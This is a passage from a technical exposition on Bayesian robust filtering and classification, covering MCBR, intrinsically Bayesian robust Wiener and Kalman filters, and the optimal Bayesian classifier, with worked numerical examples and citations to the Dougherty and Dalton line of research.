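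With the first prior, MCBR lowers the average error by .05, but its error reaches 1.72 in the worst state. The minimax filter's error never exceeds 1.00.

### Why they chose among state-optimal filters

These researchers considered only state-optimal filters because they began by asking how much worse a filter designed for one state, or set of conditions, would perform in others. The natural next question was which state to design for, which limits the choice to state-optimal filters. The restriction had also done little harm in minimax filtering, where a saddle point usually made the best filter state-optimal anyway.

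Considering only state-optimal designs was also convenient, because engineers already knew how to find the optimal filter for a given state and only had to compare the results. In some problems this meant choosing one number. *Robust openings in the context of a prior distribution* (1999) deals with openings, which keep the parts of a binary image that a chosen shape can fit inside and remove everything else. The designer chooses the shape's size, t, and the best t depends on the sizes of the objects and the specks of noise in the image.

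But the group also looked beyond state-optimal filters. The openings paper defines a "global" filter by averaging the optimal size t over the prior, and this average might not be optimal for any state in the class. In *Robust optimal granulometric bandpass filters*, Dougherty and Chen (2001) studied filters that pass objects in certain size ranges. They hoped to find a global filter with a smaller average increase in error than every state-specific filter, or at least close to that of the best one. For binary filters, Grigoryan and Dougherty had already given conditions under which a global filter beats every state-specific one.

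A global filter built from average conditions need not have the lowest average error of all possible filters. To guarantee the lowest, the designer has to minimise the average error directly. Sternad, Ahlén and Ohrn did this for linear filters in their 1993 conference paper *A probabilistic approach to multivariable robust filtering prediction and smoothing*, averaging the squared error over random errors in the signal model. So even before 1999, the restricted search wasn't the only option for linear filters.

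Restricting the search to state-optimal designs also does not always save work. With ten states, the designer needs ten optimal filters and a ten-by-ten table of errors. With a continuum of states, the search can become infeasible. Dalton and colleagues found this in clustering, where the unrestricted problem is typically much easier to solve analytically.

### From filters to classifiers

Dougherty, Hua, Xiong and Chen applied this theory to classification in *Optimal Robust Classifiers* (2005). In this setting, the maximally robust state is the one whose classifier has the lowest average error across all states.

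They preferred this Bayesian rule to minimax because minimax tends to give too much weight to states in which classification is very difficult. Eldar and Merhav had made a similar objection to minimax filters.

They applied the theory to linear and quadratic discriminants. A linear discriminant separates the classes with a straight boundary, which is optimal for Gaussian classes with the same covariance (each class has the same spread as the others in any given direction). If the covariances differ, the optimal boundary is generally quadratic.

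Linear discriminants make the comparison across states easy, because their error in any Gaussian state has a formula. Suppose the classifier gives label 1 when a·x > b, where a is a list of weights, one for each feature. Let μ₀ and μ₁ be the class means, c the share of class 0, and s₀ and s₁ the standard deviations of a·X in the two classes. Then

> error = c·Q((b − a·μ₀)/s₀) + (1 − c)·Q((a·μ₁ − b)/s₁)

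where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The designer can use this to fill in the whole table of errors, one row for each design state and one column for each true state.

The filter theory concentrated on cases in which the engineer knows each candidate distribution fully and uses a fixed set of observed variables. Classifier designers usually have to train on data and choose features, so Dougherty and his co-authors looked for the maximally robust pair of a state and a feature set at a given sample size.

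It makes sense to choose the features and the classifier together. Suppose there are two independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, and the classes are equally common. The mean of feature 1 is 2 units higher in class 1 in both states. The mean of feature 2 is 2 units higher in class 1 in state A but 2 units lower in state B, and the two states are equally likely. The classifier that is optimal for A and uses both features has an error of .079 in A and .500 in B, an average of .289. The classifier that uses only feature 1 has an error of .159 in both states. Leaving out feature 2 therefore nearly halves the average error, even though the feature is useful in each state taken separately.

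A small sample is another reason to use fewer features. With ten features, a linear discriminant requires estimates of 20 means and 55 variances and covariances. A quadratic discriminant requires estimates of 20 means and 110 variances and covariances, so its more flexible boundary may not improve classification with a small sample.

### An example with one threshold

The three rules can be compared on a single measurement that is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both classes. Its mean is 0 in class 0 and θ in class 1. The two classes are equally common, and θ is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The classes overlap heavily when θ is 1 and are well separated when it is 3.

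For a known θ, the Bayes classifier puts the threshold halfway between the means and gives label 1 to everything above it. The state-optimal thresholds are therefore .5 and 1.5. A threshold t has an error of

> ½ [ Q(t) + Q(θ − t) ]

| Choice | Threshold | Error if θ = 1 | Error if θ = 3 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | .5 | .309 | .157 | .233 |
| MCBR | 1.5 | .379 | .067 | .223 |
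| Average of the two state-optimal thresholds | 1.0 | .329 | .091 | .210 |
| Lowest average error (IBR) | 1.05 | .333 | .086 | .210 |

The minimax threshold is .5, even without the restriction to state-optimal classifiers. No classifier can have an error below .309 when θ is 1. The threshold .5 achieves that error, and its error is lower when θ is 3. The 2005 paper's complaint applies here, because minimax gives the lowest possible error in the difficult state, but its error in the easy state is .157, more than twice the lowest possible error of .067.

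Minimising the worst regret also needs no prior, but it gives a threshold of about 1.02, a regret of .022 in both states and an average error of .210. The complaint is about comparing raw errors between states of different difficulty, and averaging is only one way to address it.

The MCBR threshold is 1.5, which makes θ = 3 the maximally robust state. But both thresholds near the middle have a lower average error. The threshold 1.0, chosen by the same method as the global filter for openings, is almost as good as the best possible one, but the designer only knows that after calculating the errors.

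The IBR threshold is the point where the class-0 density equals the average of the two possible class-1 densities. Dougherty and Dalton explain that the designer can find an unrestricted solution point by point in this way, without calculating the error of every classifier.

The restriction also makes the chosen threshold jump as the prior changes. MCBR keeps the threshold at 1.5 until the probability of θ = 1 reaches about .56, then switches to .5. The IBR threshold moves gradually and is about .98 at that point. The restriction also raises the average error most there, from .225 for IBR to .242 for MCBR.

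### When the restriction matters

Suppose the designer admits every θ from 1 to 3 as a design state, but still believes the true value is 1 or 3 with equal probability. The threshold 1.05 is optimal for θ = 2.1, so it is now state-optimal and the designer can choose it under MCBR. Restricting the choice to state-optimal designs therefore no longer increases the average error. The same is true if θ can take any value in the range. With all values equally likely, the best threshold is about 1.01, which is optimal for a θ of about 2.02.

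This works because the best classifier on average has the same form as the state-optimal ones, a single threshold with class 1 above it. If the forms differ, adding intermediate states may not help. Suppose a disease shifts a gene's activity by 2 units in the same direction in every patient, and the designer considers up and down equally likely. Healthy people have a mean of 0, the standard deviation is 1 in both groups, and the groups are equally common. A state-optimal classifier reports disease on one side only, above 1 or below −1. Its error is .159 if the direction is right and .579 if it is wrong, an average of .369. The best classifier on average reports disease when the activity is more than 1.34 from zero in either direction, and its error is .217 in both states.

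Considering other non-zero shifts as design states would barely help, because the candidates would still be one-sided, and the best one-sided threshold has an average error of .359.

Restricting the choice to state-optimal designs does no harm if the average of the states' distributions is itself one of the states, because the Bayes classifier for that state has the lowest average error of all classifiers. A convex uncertainty class satisfies this condition whenever the average exists. The result also holds for noncausal Wiener filters when the classes of signal and noise spectra are convex. But a family of distributions with a few unknown parameters is often not convex. For example, an average of Gaussians with different means is not Gaussian. In such families, the designer has to check whether the best operator on average is state-optimal.

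MCBR does not take the worst case into account, even though it chooses only from designs that are optimal for some state. In the threshold example with equal prior probabilities, its error in the difficult state is .379, compared with .309 for minimax and .333 for IBR. If the probability of θ = 1 is .6, MCBR switches to the threshold .5 and its worst error is .309, lower than IBR's .324. The designer cannot count on this advantage, because it depends on which thresholds are available and how the prior ranks them. If the probability of θ = 1 falls to .01, MCBR returns to the threshold 1.5 and its worst error is again .379.

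## Optimal classifiers from an averaged distribution, 2011 to 2015

Under MCBR, the designer finds the optimal classifier for each state and then compares them. Dalton and Dougherty (2013), in *Optimal classifiers with minimum expected error within a Bayesian framework*, removed the restriction to state-optimal classifiers and the need to compare them. In their method, the designer averages the states into a single distribution and finds its Bayes classifier, and no other classifier has a lower average error.

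The 2005 work on robust classifiers began with the question of which state to design for. Dalton and Dougherty (2011), in *Bayesian Minimum Mean-Square Error Estimation for Classification Error*, began instead with how to estimate the error of a classifier already trained on a small sample. Their estimate is the classifier's average error over the states, weighted by the posterior. A designer who can calculate this average for any classifier can also look for the classifier that minimizes it, and has no reason to consider only state-optimal ones.

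Statisticians had been averaging over unknown parameters for Gaussian classes since the 1960s, and *Bayesian Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* (Srivastava, Gupta and Frigyik, 2007) had derived a Bayesian classifier of this kind. The 2013 work treated the classifier and the estimate of its error within one model, and connected both to robust design.

### Why averaging the distributions is enough

In state θ, let c_θ be the share of class 0, and let f_θ(x|0) and f_θ(x|1) be the class-conditional densities, which describe how the features vary within each class. A classifier ψ makes an error on class-0 objects wherever it gives label 1, and on class-1 objects wherever it gives label 0:

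> ε_θ(ψ) = Σ over x with ψ(x) = 1 of c_θ f_θ(x|0) + Σ over x with ψ(x) = 0 of (1 − c_θ) f_θ(x|1)

For continuous features, integrals replace the sums.

Now keep the classifier fixed and average over the states. The two sets of x stay the same, because they depend only on the classifier. The state affects only the terms inside the sums, so the average of the sums is the sum of the averages:

> E_θ[ε_θ(ψ)] = Σ over x with ψ(x) = 1 of m₀(x) + Σ over x with ψ(x) = 0 of m₁(x)
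>
> where m₀(x) = E_θ[c_θ f_θ(x|0)] and m₁(x) = E_θ[(1 − c_θ) f_θ(x|1)]

Each x contributes to exactly one of the two sums. Labeling x as 1 adds m₀(x) to the average error and labeling it as 0 adds m₁(x), so the designer should give each x the label of the class with the larger averaged mass. No classifier has a lower average error, because none adds less at any x.

The averaged masses sum to 1 over all x and both classes, so they form a feature-label distribution. This is the effective distribution, and the classifier just described is its Bayes classifier. In the two-bin medical test, with a prior of .7 on state A, the calculation is as follows:

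| Reading | Averaged mass, class 0 | Averaged mass, class 1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin 1 (low) | .7 × .40 + .3 × .20 = .34 | .7 × .25 + .3 × .30 = .265 | 0 |
| Bin 2 (high) | .7 × .20 + .3 × .10 = .17 | .7 × .15 + .3 × .40 = .225 | 1 |

The average error is the sum of the smaller masses, .265 + .17 = .435, as before. With two bins there are only four classifiers to compare, so the method saves little work. A binary image filter with a 3 × 3 window has 2⁵¹² possible designs, but with this method the designer makes only 512 comparisons, one for each pattern.

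The proof requires the cost to be an average. A classifier's worst-case error doesn't split up in this way, because changing the label at one point can change which state is the worst. The proof also requires that the designer can label each point separately. If the boundary has to be a straight line, the label at one point limits the labels at others, and the designer has to compare the average errors of different lines. In their review of the theory, Dougherty and Dalton mention that one reason to accept this restriction is that the average error of a linear classifier has an exact formula in the Gaussian model.

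### Averaging the class share separately

Dalton and Dougherty assume that the class share c is independent of the parameters of the class-conditional densities. The average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, so the rule becomes

> label x as 0 if E[c] f(x|0) ≥ (1 − E[c]) f(x|1), and as 1 otherwise

where f(x|0) and f(x|1) are the averages of f_θ(x|0) and f_θ(x|1) over the states. They call these averages the effective class-conditional densities. The assumption holds automatically if the designer knows c. It also allows the two class densities to depend on each other, for example by sharing an unknown covariance.

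The medical test violates this assumption because the disease is more common in state B than in A, and people who have it are also more likely to get a high reading in B (57% against 38%). Averaging separately gives class-1 masses of .277 and .213 instead of .265 and .225. The labels are still correct with the original prior, but the calculated average error is .447 instead of .435.

With a prior of .85 on A, separate averaging also gives a wrong label. For a high reading, the correct masses are .185 for class 0 and .1875 for class 1, so the correct label is 1. Separate averaging gives a class-1 mass of .180 and label 0. When c depends on the other parameters, the designer should therefore average the products, as in the proof.

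### From the prior to the posterior

When labelled data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each state's prior probability by the probability of the data in that state and rescales the results to sum to 1. The proof also holds with these posterior weights, so the same method gives the OBC.

Suppose the designer of the medical test draws people at random from the population, and the first two each have the disease and a high reading. Such people make up 15% of the population in state A and 40% in state B.

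| People observed | Probability of A | Bin 1 masses (class 0, class 1) | Bin 2 masses (class 0, class 1) | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | .70 | .340, .265 | .170, .225 | 0 then 1 |
| One | .47 | .293, .277 | .147, .283 | 0 then 1 |
| Two | .25 | .249, .288 | .125, .338 | Always 1 |

After the designer samples two such people, state B is probable enough for "always 1" to have the lowest expected error. If B is the true state and the designer keeps sampling, the probability of A tends to zero and the OBC converges to "always 1", the Bayes classifier for B.

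Dalton's *Application of the Sample-Conditioned MSE to Non-Linear Classification and Censored Sampling* summarises this convergence more generally for the discrete and Gaussian models. Under mild conditions, the posterior concentrates on the true parameters as the data accumulate, provided that the prior does not exclude them. The effective densities then approach the true ones, and the OBC approaches the Bayes classifier. A more informative prior may speed up convergence, but it can slow convergence if most of its weight is far from the true parameters.

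What the data reveal about c depends on how researchers collect them. If they sample at random from the population, the number of class-0 objects, n₀, is informative. With a beta prior on c, which has two constants α and β, the posterior average after n observations is

> E[c] = (n₀ + α) / (n + α + β)

A uniform prior on c has α = β = 1. But medical researchers often decide in advance how many patients of each kind to include, so the class counts carry no information about c. Knight, Ivanov and Dougherty (2014) had this problem in *MCMC implementation of the optimal Bayesian classifier for non-Gaussian models*, with 484 specimens of one type of lung cancer and 470 of another, so they used cancer records from 2006 to 2010 to set c to about .34.

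### An example with three bins and eight observations

The medical test had only two states, but in the discrete model the designer usually allows every possible set of bin probabilities. The designer then puts a Dirichlet prior on them, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to 1. The prior has a constant α_j for each bin, which acts like a count of imaginary earlier observations in that bin. If all the constants are 1, the prior is uniform.

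If U_j of the n₀ class-0 observations fall in bin j, the effective density for class 0 is

> f(j|0) = (U_j + α_j) / (n₀ + Σα)

and the formula for class 1 has the same form.

Suppose there are three bins, the classes are equally common, and the prior is uniform. The designer observes four objects from each class.

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-0 observations | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Class-1 observations | 0 | 2 | 2 |
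| Effective density, class 0 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 |
| Effective density, class 1 | 1/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| Label | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each class makes up half the population, so the expected error is ½ × (1/7 + 2/7 + 1/7) = 2/7, or about .286. On the training data, the same classifier gets only one of the eight objects wrong, the class-0 object in bin 2.

The effective distribution here is one of the states, because the uncertainty class contains every distribution on three bins. MCBR would therefore choose the same classifier. The discrete histogram rule, which takes a majority vote in each bin, would also choose it. Under a uniform prior, the OBC always matches this rule when the two classes have equal numbers of observations, except possibly in how ties are broken.

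The majority vote and the OBC can disagree when the sample contains unequal numbers of objects from the two classes. Suppose there are eight bins, c also has a uniform prior, and a random sample contains 2 class-0 and 14 class-1 objects. One bin contains only a single class-0 object. The majority vote labels that bin 0. The OBC compares (3/18) × (2/10) = .033 for class 0 with (15/18) × (1/22) = .038 for class 1, and labels it 1. Class 1 seems so much more common that one class-0 observation doesn't outweigh it.

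Dougherty and Dalton compared the two rules on distributions drawn at random from uniform priors, with 100,000 repetitions. The OBC had the lower average error, and the gap widened with more bins.

### Estimating the error

The figure of 2/7 is a Bayesian error estimate, which is the classifier's average error over the posterior. It is the best estimate in the mean-square sense because the average of an uncertain quantity has the smallest expected squared distance from it. The effective distribution gives this estimate for any classifier, including one trained by another method.

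Other error estimates for the three-bin classifier differ widely. The error on the training data is 1/8, which is optimistic because the same data determined the labels. Leave-one-out estimation for the majority vote gives 3/8 if ties go to class 0 and 1/8 if they go to class 1. The Bayesian estimate partly reflects the prior, under which any classifier has an expected error of 1/2 before data arrive. With ten times as many observations in the same proportions, the Bayesian estimate falls to .151, much closer to the training error of .125.

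A classifier has only one error under the effective distribution, so we cannot tell from it how far the true error could be from 2/7. Dalton and Yousefi (2015), in *On optimal Bayesian classification and risk estimation under multiple classes*, describe a way to find out by considering two future objects instead of one.

We can calculate the variance of the class-0 error rate from two class-0 objects in the same unknown state. The classifier misclassifies a class-0 object that falls in bin 2 or bin 3, which has probability 3/7 for the first object. If the first is misclassified, the designer updates the counts, and the probability for the second rises to 4/8. The probability that both are misclassified is 3/7 × 4/8 = .214. This equals the average of the squared error rate for class 0, because in any one state the probability of two errors is the error rate squared. Subtracting the square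 of the average error rate, (3/7)² = .184, leaves a variance of .031.

The same calculation for class 1 gives a variance of .015. Each class has a weight of ½, so the variance of the overall error is ¼ × (.031 + .015) = .0115. With eight observations, the designer should therefore expect an error of .286, with a standard deviation of .107. With eighty observations in the same proportions, the expected error falls to .151 and the standard deviation to .036.

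In the discrete model, under mild conditions on the prior, the root-mean-square difference between the Bayesian estimate and the true error is at most 1/√(4n) for any classifier, where n is the number of observations. For 30 observations the bound is .091, which is far tighter than the leave-one-out bound that holds for every distribution. The Bayesian bound is tighter because it applies to an average over the prior and posterior, so it isn't guaranteed to hold when the prior is wrong.

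Dougherty and Dalton also report a test of leave-one-out estimation on data from 295 breast cancer patients. Researchers trained a linear discriminant on 50 patients at a time and used the rest to measure its true error. Over 10,000 repetitions, the estimates varied widely and had almost no relationship to the true errors. In a simulation with 16 bins and 30 training points, the Bayesian estimate typically differed from the true error by about .05. Its overall root-mean-square difference was less than half that of leave-one-out. The simulation favoured the Bayesian estimate because it generated the distributions from that estimator's own prior.

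Dalton (2012) found in her dissertation, *Analysis and Optimization of Classifier Error Estimator Performance*, that the Bayesian estimate works especially well when the true error is moderate. She also proposed using the estimate's standard deviation to decide when to stop collecting data. The three-bin designer, for example, might continue until the standard deviation is below .05.

### Gaussian classes

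In the Gaussian model, each class has an unknown mean and covariance. The usual prior has four constants for each class. The vector m is the expected mean, and ν is the number of observations that this expectation is worth. The matrix S sets the expected covariance, and κ controls how strongly the prior favours it. After n observations of a class, with sample mean x̄ and sample covariance Σ̂, the updated constants are

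> ν* = ν + n, κ* = κ + n, m* = (νm + nx̄)/(ν + n)
>
> S* = S + (n − 1)Σ̂ + [νn/(ν + n)] (x̄ − m)(x̄ − m)ᵀ

The new centre m* lies between the expected mean and the sample mean. The last term of S* widens the expected spread if the two means are far apart.

Averaging the Gaussians over the posterior gives a multivariate Student-t density. Like a Gaussian, it has a single peak, but it has heavier tails because the average includes Gaussians with large spreads. With D features, its constants are

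> degrees of freedom k = κ* − D + 1, centre m*, scale matrix [(ν* + 1)/(kν*)] S*

The fewer the degrees of freedom, the heavier the tails. As observations accumulate, k grows and the density approaches a Gaussian.

For example, suppose there is one feature, the classes are equally common, and the effective densities have centres 0 and 3 and a scale of 1. The designer has seen few objects from class 0 and many from class 1, so the densities have 3 and 30 degrees of freedom. A classifier that treated both as Gaussians with equal spread would have one threshold, at 1.5. The OBC gives label 1 between about 1.47 and 6.6 and label 0 everywhere else. A value of 8 is closer to the centre of class 1, but class 0 is the more probable source because the designer is so unsure of its spread.

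The shape of the boundary depends on what the designer knows about the covariances:

- If the designer knows both covariances, the effective densities are Gaussians, with each covariance multiplied by (ν* + 1)/ν* to allow for uncertainty about the mean. The boundary is straight if the enlarged covariances are equal, and otherwise quadratic.
- If the classes share an unknown covariance, the two Student-t densities have the same degrees of freedom, and the boundary is at most quadratic. It is straight if the classes are equally common and have the same ν*.
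- If each class has its own unknown covariance, the densities can have different degrees of freedom. The boundary is then a polynomial, generally of higher order than quadratic. If the degrees of freedom are equal, it is at most quadratic.

Dalton and Yousefi report that, when the priors carry little information, the OBC behaves much like a linear discriminant if the model assumes the classes share a covariance, and much like a quadratic discriminant if it gives each class its own. Dalton and Dougherty showed that any invertible transformation of the features, such as changing the units of measurement or taking the logarithm of a positive measurement, leaves the OBC's decisions unchanged.

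In the conference paper on censored sampling, Dalton compared the OBC with a linear discriminant on two features. The simulation drew many pairs of Gaussian classes from a moderately informative prior, which the OBC also used, and generated 60 training points for each pair. The Bayes error averaged .158, the linear discriminant's error .170 and the OBC's .162. The OBC therefore removed about two-thirds of the linear discriminant's excess over the Bayes error.

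The difference was larger when data collection could stop early. The simulation started with two points from each class and added four at a time until the standard deviation of the true error was no more than .0295 and a few other conditions held. The linear discriminant needed 62.1 points on average and had an average error of .169, while the OBC needed 35.8 and had an average error of .165. If each point is a patient, needing 26 fewer could matter more than the small improvement in accuracy.

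These results show what the method can achieve with a correct prior. In practice, someone has to choose the prior's constants. *Accurate Bayesian Data Classification without Hyperparameter Cross-validation* (Sheikh and Coolen, 2017) calculates them from the data for a related Gaussian model.

### Several classes and unequal losses

Dalton and Yousefi extended the theory to any number of classes and to mistakes of unequal seriousness. Let λ(i, y) be the loss from giving label i to an object of class y. At each x, the designer chooses the label i that minimises

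> Σ over classes y of λ(i, y) E[c_y] f(x|y)

where c_y is the share of class y. The proof is almost the same as for two classes. Expected loss is still linear in the distribution, and the designer can still minimise it one point at a time.

In the three-bin example, suppose class 1 is a disease, and missing it is five times as bad as a false alarm. In bin 1, the averaged masses are 4/14 for class 0 and 1/14 for class 1. Label 0 has an expected loss of 5 × 1/14 = .357 there, and label 1 has an expected loss of 4/14 = .286. The best classifier therefore assigns label 1 to all three bins. Its expected loss is .500, compared with .571 for the original classifier.

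Dalton and Yousefi tested the method on simulated problems with up to five classes and 20 features. They generated 10,000 sets of Gaussian classes from the prior and trained each classifier on a small sample. In a test with five classes, two features and two training points per class, the optimal Bayesian classifier had an average error of about .16. The next best method, a support vector machine with a curved boundary, averaged about .22. The Bayesian classifier's error also varied less, with a standard deviation of .065 against .09.

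The Bayesian classifier was certain to have the lowest average error in these simulations, because the classes were drawn from its own prior. The useful result is the size of its advantage, which was largest for small samples. It had no such guarantee on real data. On the breast cancer data, a linear discriminant did better than the Bayesian classifier with separate covariances, but the version with a shared covariance did at least as well as the linear discriminant.

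The uncertainty class can also come from a model of how the data arise. *Optimal cancer prognosis under network uncertainty* (2015) covers four prognosis classes and an uncertain gene network. Each network determines both a prognosis and a long-run distribution of gene activity, so a prior on the networks gives a prior on the distributions. If doctors knew a patient's network, they would know the prognosis without measuring gene activity. Since they don't know the network, the measurement helps them judge which networks are plausible.

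### Sampling when there is no formula

In the Dirichlet and Gaussian models, the posterior has the same form as the prior, so the effective densities are easy to calculate. Many other models have no formula for these densities. Knight and his co-authors wanted to classify tumours using RNA sequencing, which counts the fragments of genetic material from each gene. In their model, the logarithms of the gene concentrations follow a Gaussian distribution, and sequencing adds random counting noise. The counts therefore vary more than they would from counting noise alone, as they do in real sequencing data.

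They approximated the effective densities with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method for drawing states from a posterior without a formula for it. The computer starts from one state and repeatedly proposes a small random change. For both the old state and the new one, it multiplies the prior by the probability of the data. It accepts the change if the new product is higher, and otherwise accepts it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old. In the long run, the computer visits each region of states in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

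With M of the visited states, θ₁ to θ_M, the effective density is approximately

> f(x|y) ≈ (1/M) Σ f(x|y, θᵢ)

The designer then compares the two classes at each x as usual. In the sequencing model, even f(x|y, θᵢ) has no simple formula, so the computer estimates it with further random draws of the gene concentrations.

Using four genes at a time, Knight and colleagues compared this classifier with a linear discriminant, a support vector machine with a curved boundary and a three-nearest-neighbor classifier. To make the test fairer, they generated the simulated data from distributions other than those in the classifier's prior. When the two classes shared a covariance, the OBC had a lower error than the support vector machine once there were more than 10 training samples. With separate covariances, it did better than the other methods at nearly every sample size.

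They also tested the methods on the two types of lung cancer, with 10,000 random choices of training patients and genes. They chose genes with low activity, averaging 1 to 10 counts, to make classification harder. The OBC had the lowest average error at most training sizes. Using the remaining genes to set the prior made no apparent difference, although it had improved results on simulated data.

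Most classifiers eventually get worse if the designer keeps adding features without adding data. Knight and his co-authors note that the OBC does not have this problem within its assumed model. An extra feature cannot raise the lowest expected error, because a classifier that ignores the feature is still an option.

The practical limit is computing time, because the work at each step grows with the cube of the number of genes. The researchers used four genes because their comparisons needed tens of thousands of runs, which left only about 30 seconds of processor time for each. For a single data set, they could classify with 50 genes within hours on an ordinary workstation.

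## The same step in filtering, 2014 to 2018

The averaging step that gave the optimal classifier also works for filters. In *Intrinsically Optimal Bayesian Robust Filtering*, Dalton and Dougherty (2014) dropped the restriction to state-optimal filters and looked for the filter with the lowest average error in a full class, such as all linear filters. The solution has the same form as the ordinary one. For a Wiener filter, the engineer averages the power spectra over the prior and uses the averages in the usual formula. Without this shortcut, they write, finding the best state-optimal filter depends on "grinding out the optimization".

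### Averaging the spectra

Let S̄(ω) and N̄(ω) be the signal and noise spectra averaged over the states. These are the effective spectra. If signal and noise are uncorrelated, the IBR filter has the gain

> H = S̄ / (S̄ + N̄)

In the earlier two-band filter example, the noise has power 1 in each band, and the signal powers are (1.8, 0.2), (1, 1) or (0.2, 1.8) with probabilities .8, .1 and .1. The effective signal spectrum is (1.56, 0.44), so the gains are .61 and .31. The average error is .915, compared with .95 for the MCBR filter. In this case the worst error also falls, from 1.72 to 1.36.

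The method works because of the way the correlations enter the squared error of a linear filter. Suppose the filter estimates a signal value Y by a weighted sum of observations, Σ gᵢXᵢ. In any one state, its mean squared error is

> E[Y²] − 2 Σᵢ gᵢ E[Y Xᵢ] + Σᵢ Σⱼ gᵢ gⱼ E[Xᵢ Xⱼ]

The correlations depend on the state. If the engineer keeps the filter's weights fixed and averages over the states, each correlation becomes its average and nothing else changes.

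Dehghannasiri (2016), in *Optimal Experimental Design in the Context of Objective-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, gives the rest of the argument. The averaged correlations are always the correlations of some Gaussian process. Any linear filter's error on that process equals its average error over the uncertainty class, so the ordinary optimal filter for the process is the IBR filter. The process need not be one of the states.

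The error depends only on correlations because the filter is linear and the error is squared, which leaves only products of two quantities in the formula. With absolute error or nonlinear filters, it would depend on more than the correlations. The engineer could still average the complete distributions, as in classification, but would then need the best filter for a complicated mixture. Dalton and Dougherty obtained the same kind of result for morphological filters, the family that includes openings, using other characteristics in place of spectra.

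### One signal and two possible noise levels

The smallest example has one signal value with variance 1 and one noisy observation of it. The noise variance R is .5 or 4 with equal probability. A filter multiplies the observation by a gain g, and its error is

> (1 − g)² + g²R

For a known noise variance R, the best gain is 1/(1 + R), which is .667 for R = .5 and .2 for R = 4. The effective noise variance is the average of the two, (.5 + 4)/2 = 2.25, so the IBR gain is 1/3.25 = .308.

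| Choice | Gain | Error if R = .5 | Error if R = 4 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for R = .5 | .667 | .333 | 1.889 | 1.111 |
| Optimal for R = 4 (minimax and MCBR) | .200 | .660 | .800 | .730 |
| Average of the two optimal gains | .433 | .415 | 1.072 | .744 |
| IBR | .308 | .527 | .858 | .692 |

Minimax and MCBR both give the gain of .2. This is also the minimax choice among all linear filters, as is usually the case when only the noise strength is uncertain. Compared with this gain, the IBR gain lowers the average error by .038 and raises the worst-case error by .058.

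Averaging the two optimal gains does worse than MCBR here, although averaging the two optimal thresholds worked well in the classification example. The gain is not a linear function of the noise variance, so the average gain differs from the gain for the average variance, and only the latter is certain to minimise the average error.

As with the thresholds, MCBR would give the IBR gain if the designer included every noise variance between .5 and 4 among the design states.

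### An uncertain blur behaves like extra noise

It isn't always right to average the unknown parameter itself. Dehghannasiri works through the case in which a signal is blurred before the noise is added. Let B(ω) be the factor by which the blur multiplies the signal at each frequency. If B is real and uncertain and the spectra are known, the IBR gain is

> H = E[B] S / (E[B²] S + N)

The average of B² equals the square of the average of B plus the variance of B. The filter therefore treats an uncertain blur as a known one plus extra noise, whose power is the variance of B times the signal power.

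For example, let a single band have signal power 10 and noise power 1, and let B be .5 or 1.5 with equal probability. Then E[B] is 1 and E[B²] is 1.25, so the IBR gain is 10/13.5 = .74 and the average error is 2.59. An engineer who assumed the average blur would use a gain of 10/11 = .91 and have an average error of 2.98. Even with a noiseless sensor, the IBR filter's average error would be 2.0, because the blur would still be unknown.

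Dalton and Dougherty describe earlier Bayesian work on robust filters as limited to state-optimal designs, but Sternad and Ahlén's 1993 work on linear filters had no such limit. *Robust Wiener Filtering Based on Probabilistic Descriptions of Model Errors* called the filter with the lowest average squared error a "cautious Wiener filter". It cites averaged-error designs from as early as 1975, which relied on approximations for small uncertainties. The 2014 paper contributed a general principle that covers more kinds of filter.

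Because Sternad and Ahlén's filters use observations only up to a chosen time, the designer has to factor the averaged spectrum of the observations into a form that a causal filter can use, rather than just compute a gain for each frequency. This is hardly more work than designing an ordinary filter. In their numerical example, allowing for uncertainty reduced the magnitude of the weight on the newest observation from 1.84 to 1.33 and made the weights on older observations decay faster.

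They also compared their filter with minimax filters under two assumptions about the unknown coefficients. Both assumptions gave the coefficients the same variances, but one allowed rare values much further from the centre. The averaged filter was the same in both cases, since it depends only on means and covariances. The minimax filter performed worse under the most typical conditions because its design had to account for the rare, distant values. When the measurement noise was strong, the minimax filter and one that ignored the uncertainty performed about the same.

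### The IBR Kalman filter step by step

Unlike the standard Wiener filter, a Kalman filter can handle signals whose average behaviour changes. It updates its estimate each time an observation arrives. Dehghannasiri, Esfahani and Dougherty (2017) derived the version with the lowest average error when the noise covariances are uncertain, in *Intrinsically Bayesian Robust Kalman Filter*.

The model has two equations:

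> x_{k+1} = F x_k + u_k
>
> y_k = M x_k + v_k

The hidden vector x_k might hold a vehicle's position and velocity at time k. The matrix F describes how x_k changes from one step to the next, and M describes which parts of it the sensor measures. The process noise u_k represents unpredictable changes in the motion and has covariance Q. The observation noise v_k has covariance R. Engineers call x_k the state vector, but it is unrelated to the states θ in the uncertainty class. Each θ is a candidate for the pair (Q, R), while F and M are known.

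The ordinary Kalman filter is derived from the orthogonality principle. If a linear estimate's error is still correlated with some observation, changing the weight on that observation can reduce the error. The error of the best linear estimate is therefore uncorrelated with every observation used. The Bayesian orthogonality principle requires only that the correlation average to zero over the states.

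In the example with two noise levels, the expected product of the IBR filter's error and the observation is 1 − .308 × 1.5 = .54 when the noise variance is .5, and 1 − .308 × 5 = −.54 when it is 4. The filter gives the observation too little weight at the lower noise level and too much at the higher one, and the two products cancel.

The second ingredient is the innovation, the part of a new observation that the filter did not predict:

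> z_k = y_k − M x̂_k

where x̂_k is the prediction of x_k from the earlier observations. With known noise, innovations at different times are uncorrelated, so the filter can process each one without revisiting the others. With uncertain noise, the Bayesian innovation process has this property only on average over the states, but that is enough for the derivation. An estimate based on the innovations is as good as one based on the original observations.

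It remains to find how much weight each innovation should get. For a fixed gain K_k, the covariance of the prediction error in state θ follows

> P_{k+1} = F(I − K_k M) P_k (I − K_k M)ᵀ Fᵀ + F K_k R_θ K_kᵀ Fᵀ + Q_θ

where I is the identity matrix. As in the Wiener problem, the uncertain quantities enter linearly once the filter is fixed, so averaging over the states replaces P, R and Q by their averages P̄, R̄ and Q̄. The best gain is then the usual Kalman gain with these averages in it, called the effective Kalman gain:

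> K_k = P̄_k Mᵀ (M P̄_k Mᵀ + R̄)⁻¹

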